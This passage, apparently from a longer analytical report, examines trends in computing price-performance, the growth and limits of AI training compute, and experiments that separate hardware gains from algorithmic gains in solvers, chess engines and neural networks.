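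| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 18 and 17 months |
| 2000–2004 | 33–34% | 33–34% | about 29 months |
| 2005–2016 | 17% | 25% | 53 and 37 months |

Growth almost halved around 2000, a few years before clock speeds stalled, so the end of Dennard scaling can't be the whole explanation. SPEC also revised its benchmark programs in 2000 and 2006, close to when the growth rates changed, which may account for some of the difference. But the fall from about 60% a year to about 20% is too large for the revisions alone to explain.

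These scores measure how fast a processor runs one program at a time, the kind of work that extra cores speed up least. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and included a second kind of SPEC score, which measures how much work a processor completes when it runs many tasks at once. On this second kind of score, performance kept improving at about its old rate until around 2015. Coyle and Hampton conclude that the fall in the cost of computing did not slow until the mid-2010s.

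Their own cost figures point to an earlier date. They label the yearly rates as percentages, but the numbers are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100, so a rate of 19.5 means that a dollar bought 10^0.195, or 1.57, times as much computation each year. Converted to doubling times, the integer results and the average of all four benchmarks are:

| Period | Many tasks at once | One task at a time | Average of four benchmarks |
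|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 14 months | 33 months | 18.5 months |
| 2005–2015 | 33 months | 58 months | 40 months |
| 2015–2022 | 71 months | 150 months | about 21 years |

The cost of computation fell much more slowly after 2005 on all of these measures, and Coyle and Hampton report slowdowns in both 2005 and 2015. The average for the last period makes the slowdown look worse than it was, because it includes a floating-point test on which computation became more expensive. Shortages during the pandemic and strong demand for fast chips may have raised prices in those years. Graphics processors, which later became the main chips for AI, did better, with doubling times of about 25 months before 2015 and 44 months after.

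Cheaper transistors alone could not have doubled price-performance every eighteen months. Flamm calculates that halving a transistor's area every three years, at a nearly constant cost per area of silicon, cuts its cost by 21% a year, and that halving it every two years cuts the cost by almost 30%. Intel's figures for 2002 to 2014 imply that the cost of a transistor halved only about every 45 months. Around 2012, several companies that design chips but pay others to make them complained that the cost had stopped falling. Two of them, Nvidia and AMD, skipped a generation of manufacturing technology and waited five years before moving their graphics processors to a new one.

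### Where eighteen months fits

| Measure | Period | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of computers | 1945–2006, on average | 18.5 months | Nordhaus |
| Computations per kilowatt-hour | mid-1940s to 2009, on average | about 18 months | Koomey |
| Bits on a memory chip | from the mid-1970s | 18 months | Flamm |
| Integer performance of Intel desktop processors | 1995–2000 | 18 months | Flamm |
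| Price-performance of processors | 2000–2005 | 18.5 months | Coyle and Hampton |

The number of transistors on a processor, which most people mean by Moore's law, does not belong in this table for any long period. The two long averages at the top include some decades when performance doubled much faster than every eighteen months and others when it doubled much more slowly. The match for 2000 to 2005 is partly an accident of averaging, since the four benchmarks behind it have doubling times of 14, 14, 23 and 33 months.

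None of these matches is a reason to expect a doubling every eighteen months after 2005. At that rate, a dollar spent on processors would have bought about 100 times as much computation in 2015 as in 2005. By Coyle and Hampton's average, it bought about eight times as much.

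## How fast the computation behind AI has grown

General-purpose processors were improving slowly by the time developers began training very large neural networks. AI developers mostly use graphics processors (GPUs) and other specialised chips, which have kept improving at close to the earlier pace of general-purpose processors, but training compute has grown far faster. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, while the training compute of the largest language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. Bigger budgets and longer training runs account for most of the difference.

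### Speed, energy and price

| Measure of AI chips | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a chip in 16-bit arithmetic | 36% | 27 months |
| Computation per unit of energy | 40% | 25 months |
| Price-performance | 49% | 21 months |

The speed estimate comes from Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. The energy estimate comes from a companion piece, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which predates Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

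The price-performance figure is newer and reflects what customers bought. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI added up the peak performance of the AI chips sold and divided it by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is 36% to 66% a year. Doubling every eighteen months requires 59% a year, so the data don't rule it out.

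Price-performance rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Because the data cover twelve quarters and include one big change of generation, the estimated growth rate depends a good deal on how one fits the trend. Comparing the first and last quarters gives a factor of 2.5, or about 40% a year. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. That is a 49% annual rise in price-performance over nine years, matching the fitted rate.

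A chip's price-performance can change even when the chip does not. The H100 gave buyers 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, because its price fell and inflation reduced the value of the dollar. Profit margins also affect price-performance. In Epoch's data, Google's TPU v6e provides about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch bases the TPU's price on what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large margin.

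### Number formats, matrix units and peak speed

Part of the improvement in AI chips comes from doing less precise arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes half as much memory as a 32-bit number and half as long to move, and the circuit that multiplies it is much smaller, so designers can fit more of them on a chip. Neural networks can usually tolerate the rounding errors. In a comment on the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that older AI chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, while for Nvidia's new Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4.

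Specialised matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores, also speed up AI computation. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but only 32 input numbers, because each number is used four times. An ordinary arithmetic unit does each multiplication separately and may fetch the same number repeatedly. A matrix unit loads both matrices once and multiplies them with a single instruction, which saves time and energy.

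Rahman counts both gains on top of the 36% annual growth in speed. But lower precision can't keep adding to that growth for long, because it takes only three halvings to go from 32 bits to 4.

Estimates of price-performance differ in how they account for numerical precision. Epoch multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each, so 10¹⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic count the same as 2 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. A developer who switches from 16 bits to 8 may therefore gain more than the 49% trend. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds, which leave out the gain from lower precision.

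These are all peak speeds, which assume that every arithmetic unit is always busy, but the units often wait for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose a training step spends 60 seconds on arithmetic and 40 seconds moving data. A new chip with three times the peak arithmetic speed but only 1.5 times the memory speed would cut these to 20 and 27 seconds, so the step would run only 2.1 times as fast.

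Useful speed can grow faster than peak speed, because software and system design improve too. Among 22 models with utilisation estimates, Epoch AI found a weak upward trend in utilisation, by a factor of about 1.1 a year. The gap can be larger when companies run finished models. Jason Li reports in Epoch AI's *AI scaling* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its total 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

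### The largest training runs

The fivefold annual trend is for the five models with the most training compute at any given time. Their compute has grown by a factor of about 10,000 since 2020. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, and identifies xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Bengio and colleagues' fivefold rate is probably not independent evidence, because Epoch maintains the main public database of training runs.

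Developers rarely publish their training compute, so researchers often estimate it by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the utilisation. Outsiders may know how many chips a company owns but not how many it used for a particular model, or for how long. If the estimates of chip count, training time and utilisation are each wrong by a factor of 1.5, the total could be wrong by a factor of 3.4, which is about nine months of growth at the current rate.

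Errors of this kind affect the growth rate less than they affect the estimate for any one model. If researchers overestimated every run by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right. It would be wrong if the errors changed over time, which is a risk if companies become more secretive.

In 2018 OpenAI estimated much faster growth, reporting that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than 11-fold a year. Six more years at that rate would have multiplied training compute by more than 2 million, about 200 times the growth Epoch has found since 2020.

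The choice of models explains some of the difference. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems from DeepMind, because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. Including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterward. Epoch also suggests, though not confidently, that growth slowed because runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, whereas researchers could expand small groups of GPUs quickly.

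Excluding the AlphaGo systems made more sense when reinforcement learning was unusual. Language models are now trained this way too, so a count that left out reinforcement learning would miss an important part of their training.

### Dividing the growth

The growth is simplest to divide by physical quantities. Using models from 2018 onward, Epoch AI estimated that chip speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips per run by 1.69, and the length of a run by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips supplied 27% of the growth, more chips 41%, and longer runs 33%. The three factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch measured directly for the same period, because the information available differs from model to model.

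This division leaves out what the chips cost. If price-performance doubles every two years while training compute grows 5 times a year, the share of that growth that comes from cheaper computation is

ln 1.41 / ln 5 = 0.35 / 1.61, or about 22%

Nearly all the rest has to come from money, spent on larger clusters or on using them for longer.

Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

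| Source of growth in training compute | Growth factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.49 | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money invested in each cluster | 2.4 | 54% |
| Total | 5 | 100% |

The 2.4 is what remains after dividing 5 by the other two factors, so it includes any improvement in utilisation. Together, longer runs and more expensive clusters imply that spending on hardware time grew by a factor of about 3.4 a year. Epoch's separate estimate of annual growth in training costs is close, at a factor of 3.5, although the two estimates cover different periods. The share from price-performance would be 19% if it grew at the low end of its confidence interval and 31% at the high end.

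Data on AI chip sales give a similar answer. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on these chips rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Cheaper computation therefore accounts for about a quarter of the growth in computing power sold. But the share is nearly half if the calculation starts in the first quarter of 2024, after the initial rush to buy H100s, so a share measured over two or three years is a poor guide to the long run.

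### What could slow the growth

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a company that starts a run is largely committed to the chips and methods it has at the time. Suppose these improve at a logarithmic rate of g a year. For a run that must finish on a given date, the effective compute is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

where L is the length of the run in years. Starting earlier allows more time for training but means using worse technology. The best length is 1/g. If price-performance grows 49% a year and algorithmic efficiency triples, g is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months.

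This argument is simplified, but its answer is close to nine months, the
 point after which Epoch AI thinks longer runs stop making economic sense. Epoch expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027, with a range from 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, unless something else made up for the lost contribution of longer runs. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, but that would put more pressure on power, chip supply and finance.

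If computation is to keep growing fivefold a year while training runs lengthen by a factor of 1.4 a year, the largest cluster's computing speed has to grow about 3.6 times a year. Even if energy efficiency improves 40% a year, the cluster's power use grows about 2.6 times a year. Starting from one gigawatt, it would pass 16 gigawatts after three years. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power use of all AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

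Developers can spread a training run across several sites, but a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million by January 2028. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, the record would quadruple in the fourteen months from November 2026, while Hyperion would raise it only about 2.5 times. To keep up with the trend, someone would need to build a larger site than Hyperion by then.

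**Chip supply.** The computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing 2.5 times a year, which Epoch AI notes is down from about 6 times in 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but they may reflect only a lull before Rubin chips arrive in volume. The computing power used in the largest training runs is growing twice as fast. If both rates continued, the largest run's share of new computing power would double each year, rising from 1% to 64% in six years, for example.

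The leading developers have some room to expand their share of the world's AI compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of it in 2025. But they also need chips to serve their customers. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimate that the world's capacity to generate tokens is growing 3- to 4-fold a year while demand grows about 10-fold. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year and would still be unable to meet demand.

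When the cost of a training run grows 3.5 times a year, it rises from $1 billion to $150 billion in four years. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

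Investors have so far been willing to fund this growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studied Anthropic's expansion and concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. But the sums are now large enough to matter for the whole economy. Epoch AI estimated AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year in May 2026 and argued that producing computing power much faster would require dramatic economic changes.

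### Leading models below 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Many used considerably less. The statement covers some models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. Anthropic later said the totals include reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

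These totals are surprisingly low. If Grok 4, released in mid-2025, was on the trend of fivefold growth per year, the largest training run a year later would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Some of the most capable models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, at most 1/25 of that, which would put them at least two years behind the trend.

The disclosure is consistent with the fivefold trend, which describes the largest training runs rather than the best models. Nesov points out that because the disclosure says "most", Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP. Other companies may have exceeded it too. But the disclosure weakens the assumption that the most capable models must also be among those trained with the most compute, which outsiders have used to fill in missing data. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If other estimates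 for recent models are too high for the same reason, growth has already slowed more than the published trend suggests.

A lower FLOP count does not necessarily mean proportionately less hardware. In a revised guess, Nesov now considers a total about four times lower but only halves the hardware estimate, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. One reason is that Anthropic may have trained in 16-bit arithmetic, in which the same chips perform fewer operations per second.

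A shortage of chips probably doesn't explain the small runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in under two days. Anthropic had less computing power at the time, but Epoch estimates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure has been quadrupling each year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

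Much of that computing power goes to serving customers and to research. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single training run. Training compute per model could then stop growing while the industry's total computing power kept rising.

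## Old software on new machines: evidence from solvers and chess

Counting chips and operations shows how much computation developers used, but not what better methods added. Hardware and methods usually improve together, so a record of yearly progress can't separate their effects. Researchers can separate them by experiment if an old program and an old computer both still work, and they have tried this with optimisation, logic problems and chess.

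### Four combinations of software and machine

Suppose a calculation took 1,000 minutes with the software and computer of twenty years ago. An experimenter times it again with every combination of old and new:

| | Old machine | New machine | Gain from the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 minutes | 100 minutes | × 10 |
| New software | 50 minutes | 2 minutes | × 25 |
| Gain from the software | × 20 | × 50 | × 500 in total |

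The new machine runs the old software 10 times as fast as the old machine does, and switching to the new software on the old machine gives a speedup of 20 times. If these gains were independent, upgrading both would make the calculation 200 times as fast, and it would take 5 minutes. It takes 2 minutes, so combining the upgrades gives a further factor of 2.5. Perhaps the new program divides its work among eight cores, or stores a table that would not fit in the old machine's memory.

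As with Davidson's invented company, the shares depend on which upgrade is counted first. Hardware accounts for 37% of the logarithmic gain if the machine upgrade is counted first and 52% if the software upgrade is. Researchers who have results for only three of the four combinations of software and machine are using one of these orders, even if they didn't mean to choose one.

### A planning problem that became 43 million times faster

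The best-known figures come from *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), in which the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology argued that in many areas better algorithms had contributed far more to performance than faster processors. Its example, from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel, was a production plan computed by linear programming, which finds the best plan when the goal and all the constraints are linear formulas. The plan would have taken 82 years to compute with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, which is about 43 million times faster. The council attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

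In logarithms, algorithms account for 61% of the gain and processors for 39%, which is a more even split than the raw factors of 43,000 and 1,000 make it look. The processor factor is almost exactly what doubling every eighteen months gives over fifteen years (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so it may come from that rule of thumb rather than from a measurement.

The more serious weakness is that this is a single problem. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks Grötschel's problem was very likely chosen because its speed-up was large. The choice can matter a great deal, because speed-ups vary widely between problems. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, timed nine problems with an old solver on an old PC and a new solver on a new one. One problem ran 33 times faster on the new setup, and another ran 43,725 times faster.

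The council also cited Grötschel for a 30,000-fold algorithmic gain between 1991 and 2008 in mixed-integer programming, where some quantities must be whole numbers. Koch and colleagues describe an earlier study that ran the 1991 and 2007 versions of one solver, CPLEX, on the same hardware and found an average speed-up of 68. That average understates the speed-up, because the older version solved only 15% of the problems before time ran out. Still, a range of 68 to 30,000 is too wide to be a useful measurement. Commercial interests also complicate the evidence. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed and analysed a benchmark that showed rapid gains.

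### Twenty years of solvers

Koch and colleagues compared the leading commercial solvers of about 2001 with those of 2020. For each problem they counted only the fastest solver from each period, since a user with a hard problem would try several.

To measure hardware progress, they ran a solver from 2000 on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop PC. Over 33 linear programs, the desktop was 21 times as fast on average, ranging from 16 to 47 times. On network-flow problems it was 20 times as fast, though the advantage halved when its other cores were busy. To measure software progress, they ran both generations of solvers on the desktop and gave each up to a day per problem.

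| | Linear programming | Mixed-integer programming |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Gain from software | 9 | 50 |
| Total | 180 | 1,000 |
| Software's logarithmic share | 42% | 57% |
| Doubling time of the total | 32 months | 24 months |

So even with both sources combined, neither kind of solving doubled in speed every eighteen months.

There is no measurement of the new solvers on the Pentium III, because they will not run on it. Koch and colleagues measured the software gain on the new machine, where the new solvers could use eight cores and far more memory than the old solvers could address. This corresponds to measuring the factors of 10 and 50 in the invented example. Their product is the right total, but this method attributes to software all the gains that required both new software and new hardware.

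The factor of 50 also leaves out most of the problems, since it covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. On a standard benchmark of 240 problems, the old solvers failed on 149 even on the modern desktop, while the new ones solved those 149 in 104 seconds on average. When failures are included, the speed-up depends heavily on the time assigned to each one. If a failure counts as the full time limit, the factor is 37 with a limit of one hour and 335 with a limit of one day. If it counts as a hundred times the one-day limit, the factor is 8,125.

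Faster hardware would not have prevented many of these failures. Giving the old solvers 24 hours instead of 2, which is roughly equivalent to running them on a machine twelve times as fast, let them solve only 14 more problems.

A mixed-integer solver first ignores the requirement that some quantities be whole numbers. If the best plan then uses 2.5 trucks, the solver splits the problem in two, one version with at most 2 trucks and the other with at least 3, and keeps splitting. The number of branches can grow exponentially. A faster machine only gets through them faster, while better methods avoid most of them. The problem that was solved 43,725 times faster needed 28,354 branches with the old solver and one with the new.

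Extra cores explore many branches at once, which helps less once better software has removed the branches. Koch and colleagues think hardware and algorithms don't reinforce each other here as they used to. That would lower the leftover factor in the two-by-two table, possibly below 1.

Software can also be slow to adapt to new hardware. As far as Koch and colleagues knew, no leading solver used graphics processors in 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that linear-programming methods now use them increasingly well. It also puts the total speed-up of mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s between a thousandfold and a millionfold. The thousandfold average is at the bottom of that range.

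### Logic problems on a computer from 1999

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, tested all four combinations of old and new software on old and new hardware. Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means determining whether some choice of true or false for each variable in a logical formula makes the whole formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers for tasks such as checking chip designs. Fichte and colleagues chose three solvers released between 1996 and 2003 and three between 2016 and 2019, and ran all six on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 server, with 200 problems and 15 minutes for each.

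| Problems solved, average of three solvers | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 26% | 40% |
| New solvers | 47% | 96% |

New software on the old machine did slightly better than old software on the new machine. The two combinations tie at 124 out of 200 problems if each is credited with every problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware.

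The new machine alone added 14 percentage points and the new software alone added about 20, but together they added 69. Some of the combined gain may come from counting solved problems instead of measuring speed, because a small speedup can raise the count sharply when many problems lie just beyond the time limit. But results for individual solvers suggest that modern software depends on modern machines. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the server and only 77 on the Pentium III. Grasp, from 1996, solved 76 on the server and 73 on the Pentium III. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for MapleSat's poor result on the old machine, but suspected that tuning for modern hardware contributed.

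The rules restricted both the new software and the new hardware. Fichte and colleagues limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory and excluded programs that use several cores at once. They also avoided sets of problems that were too large for the old computer. Those larger problems are probably where new software and new hardware would have gained most from each other.

### Chess engines

Chess has a long history of competing programs and a fairly consistent measure of strength. The AI researcher Paul Christiano therefore offered prizes of up to $10,000 for tests of old and new chess engines, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). The measure is the Elo rating. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

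1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game, which is 0.64 for a lead of 100 and 0.91 for a lead of 400.

An earlier forum post, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), describes a test of new software on old machines. The tester imitated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading engine, could examine. At the speed of a 486 PC from 1994, Stockfish reached a rating of about 2850, the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips.

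The follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), uses Stockfish's measured speed on real PCs and moves the date from 1994 to 1997. Ordinary PC engines did not reach that level until about 2006, so at this standard of play, better software made up for roughly nine years of hardware progress. However, the tests allowed more memory than was realistic for older PCs. A contributor to the forum thread *Stockfish bench in i486 & Pentium 75mhz !* recalls that PCs of the 486 era had only 4 to 8 megabytes.

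The same tests show that the gain from faster hardware depends on how much computation the program already has. Halving the computation lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points when it started at 17.5 million positions per move, and by 335 points when it started at 8,500. Doubling processor speed therefore improved chess programs far more around 1990 than it does now, so no single split between hardware and software can hold for the whole history of computer chess.

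Old chess engines are harder to test on new machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) describes a 1,000-game match in which Rebel 6, an engine from the 1990s, lost every game to a modern Stockfish. This shows that the gap is large, but not how large. A second test compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to play as well as Stockfish 13. Between those years, good desktop processors became about 8 times faster at running Stockfish.

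Software therefore contributed five doublings in eight years, or one every 19 months, and hardware contributed three, or one every 32 months. Hardware accounted for 38% of the total. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, so the result may not hold for longer games.

The post's estimate that computation explains 30% to 50% of the progress in ratings seems to rest on a mistake. With 8 times the computation, Stockfish 3 gained 189 points. The post divides this by the rating gap between the two versions, which is 379 points on an independent list and 631 in Stockfish's own tests. Both gaps were measured on equal hardware, so they include only the software gain. Total progress is the software gain plus the 189 points from hardware, which makes hardware's share 33% or 23%.

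### Wider surveys

Grace looked at SAT solving, games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Algorithmic gains were roughly 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. If we count both in doublings, algorithms contributed roughly a third to a half of the total.

Grace makes clear that the estimate is rough. Hardware seemed to account for about half of the progress in chess and Go, but the chess data were very noisy. The physics examples came from a report that apparently argued for more support for simulations. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time spent on the records had also grown about ten-thousand-fold since 1990, so it was hard to tell how much of the gain came from better algorithms.

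The SAT data show why Grace trusts competitions more than retrospective examples. Problems that appeared in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011 took 35% less time on average after two years, a pace that would give a speed-up of about 4.5 times over seven years. In a collection that a SAT researcher had selected to illustrate fast progress, the time to solve one problem fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001, a factor of 180,000. The periods differ, and the collection's times may partly reflect faster hardware, but neither is likely to explain more than a small part of the gap.

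*The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022), a statistical study, finds that computing power plays a larger role, explaining 49% to 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. But methods also improved over time, so a statistical analysis can easily credit computing power with gains that came from better software. Running old software on new machines avoids this problem. The blog post *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* suggests that hardware and software progress may not be independent, since faster computers let researchers try more ideas.

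The broadest survey is *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* by Sherry and Thompson (2021), who object that the president's advisers generalised from one example. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem than that of earlier algorithms.

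Gains of this kind depend on the size of the problem. A simple way of sorting n items takes about n² steps, and a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method saves a factor of about 100 for a thousand items, 50,000 for a million and 33 million for a billion. Sherry and Thompson compared each family's average yearly improvement with that of processors on the SPEC integer benchmark:

| Problem size (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
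|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Families varied enormously around these medians. Just under half improved little or not at all, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced a method whose number of steps grew exponentially with problem size. Progress also came in rare, large jumps, unlike the fairly smooth growth of hardware. The median family improved more slowly than hardware at all three sizes and overtook it only at about a trillion items.

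Sherry and Thompson's measure misses much of what Koch and colleagues found. Linear-programming solvers became nine times faster with little theoretical progress, through better preprocessing and more careful arithmetic, which may not change how the number of steps grows with problem size. The measure can also count gains that nobody can use. The fastest known methods for multiplying matrices, the main operation in neural networks, had such large fixed overheads that Sherry and Thompson knew of no working implementation. They found that such cases were exceptions among the algorithm families for which they could reconstruct the number of steps.

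### What carries over to machine learning

The solver experiments work because the answer is exact. Two solvers that find the best production plan have done the same job, so comparing their times is fair. Training a neural network produces a statistical model whose quality has no exact definition, so researchers have to choose a test and a score. If a new method needs a tenth of the computation to match an old one on one test and a third on another, its gain can correctly be reported as either tenfold or threefold.

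The choice of scale can also change the apparent trend. For machine learning, Grace recorded accuracy instead of computing time and found steeply diminishing gains, apart from some vision tasks. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought the best language and vision software tended to level off well below human ability. But going from 90% to 95% accuracy halves the errors, which can matter more than going from 30% to 50%. Grace's range of 50% to 100% is therefore weak evidence about neural networks, which have since passed the levels where progress seemed to stall.

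Old methods may also be unable to reach the new level, as the 2001 solvers were on most of the benchmark. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* avoids this problem by measuring progress only from the first system that reached the chosen score. The resulting factor is always finite, but it leaves out the progress that made the score possible.

Trained neural networks also make it harder to separate the contributions of software and hardware, because they contain the results of a great deal of computation. The chess tests on slower machines avoided this problem by using Stockfish 8, which has no neural network. Stockfish 13 has one, so some of its advantage over Stockfish 3 may come from the computation used in training. Similarly, if a modern network were tested on an old computer, work done by new chips during training would be counted as a software improvement. A fair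 test would also train the network on the old computer, but this would take far too long for a large model.

AI progress is also harder to break down because developers change the training data along with the methods and the chips, whereas a production-planning problem is the same in 1988 and 2003. A full comparison would need eight combinations of old and new methods, chips and data instead of four. Testing old methods on new data is feasible, at least for small models, but the result may depend on size, as it does for the algorithms Sherry and Thompson studied. They suggest that algorithmic improvement has been especially important in machine learning because its data sets are so large. That is plausible, but their evidence covers only algorithms that guarantee an exact answer, which neural network training does not.

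## Measuring how much less compute the same result needs

Researchers can choose a score for neural networks to reach and measure how quickly the training compute needed to reach it falls. They find each model that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, plot the compute these models used by date, and draw a line through the points. The slope gives the halving time, which is how long it takes for the compute needed to fall by half.

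The method requires a score that stays meaningful for years and a reliable compute figure for each model, and few tasks have both. It doesn't require a theory of why models improve.

### Matching AlexNet

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI made the best-known measurement of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They used as their standard the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet labels photographs from the ImageNet collection, and in their version the right label was among the five it ranked highest 79.1% of the time. They trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to match that score.

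By 2019, EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach the same result. Hernandez and Brown give a halving time of 16 months, though a 44-fold fall over exactly seven years gives 15.4. This is close to the eighteen months in the popular claim, but it measures progress in algorithms, not hardware. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* compares the 44-fold gain with an 11-fold gain from Moore's law, assuming that hardware performance doubles every two years. Doubling every eighteen months would have given a 25-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 61% of the combined gain if hardware doubles every two years, and 54% if it doubles every eighteen months.

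EfficientNet-b0 made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. GoogLeNet, an earlier record-holder, did 2.6 times as much arithmetic per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes.

The factor of 44 depends partly on how Hernandez and Brown made the comparison. AlexNet's last 28 passes, out of 90, raised its accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.1%. If its training had ended before them, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, and the halving time over the seven years would have been 17 months. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that sets how much each training step changes the network. This often let later networks match AlexNet with two to four times less compute, while hardly affecting their final accuracy. The count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute for the automated search through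 many candidate networks that produced EfficientNet's design.

### Other tasks, other rates

Hernandez and Brown collected several more comparisons:

| Task | Older and newer system | Compute saving | Period | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, AlexNet level | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44 × | about 7 years | 16 months |
| Images, ResNet-50 level | ResNet-50, EfficientNet | 10 × | 4 years | 17 months |
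| Translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61 × | 3 years | 6 months |
| Translation | GNMT, Transformer | 9 × | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8 × | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, its rerun | 5 × | 2 months | 25 days |

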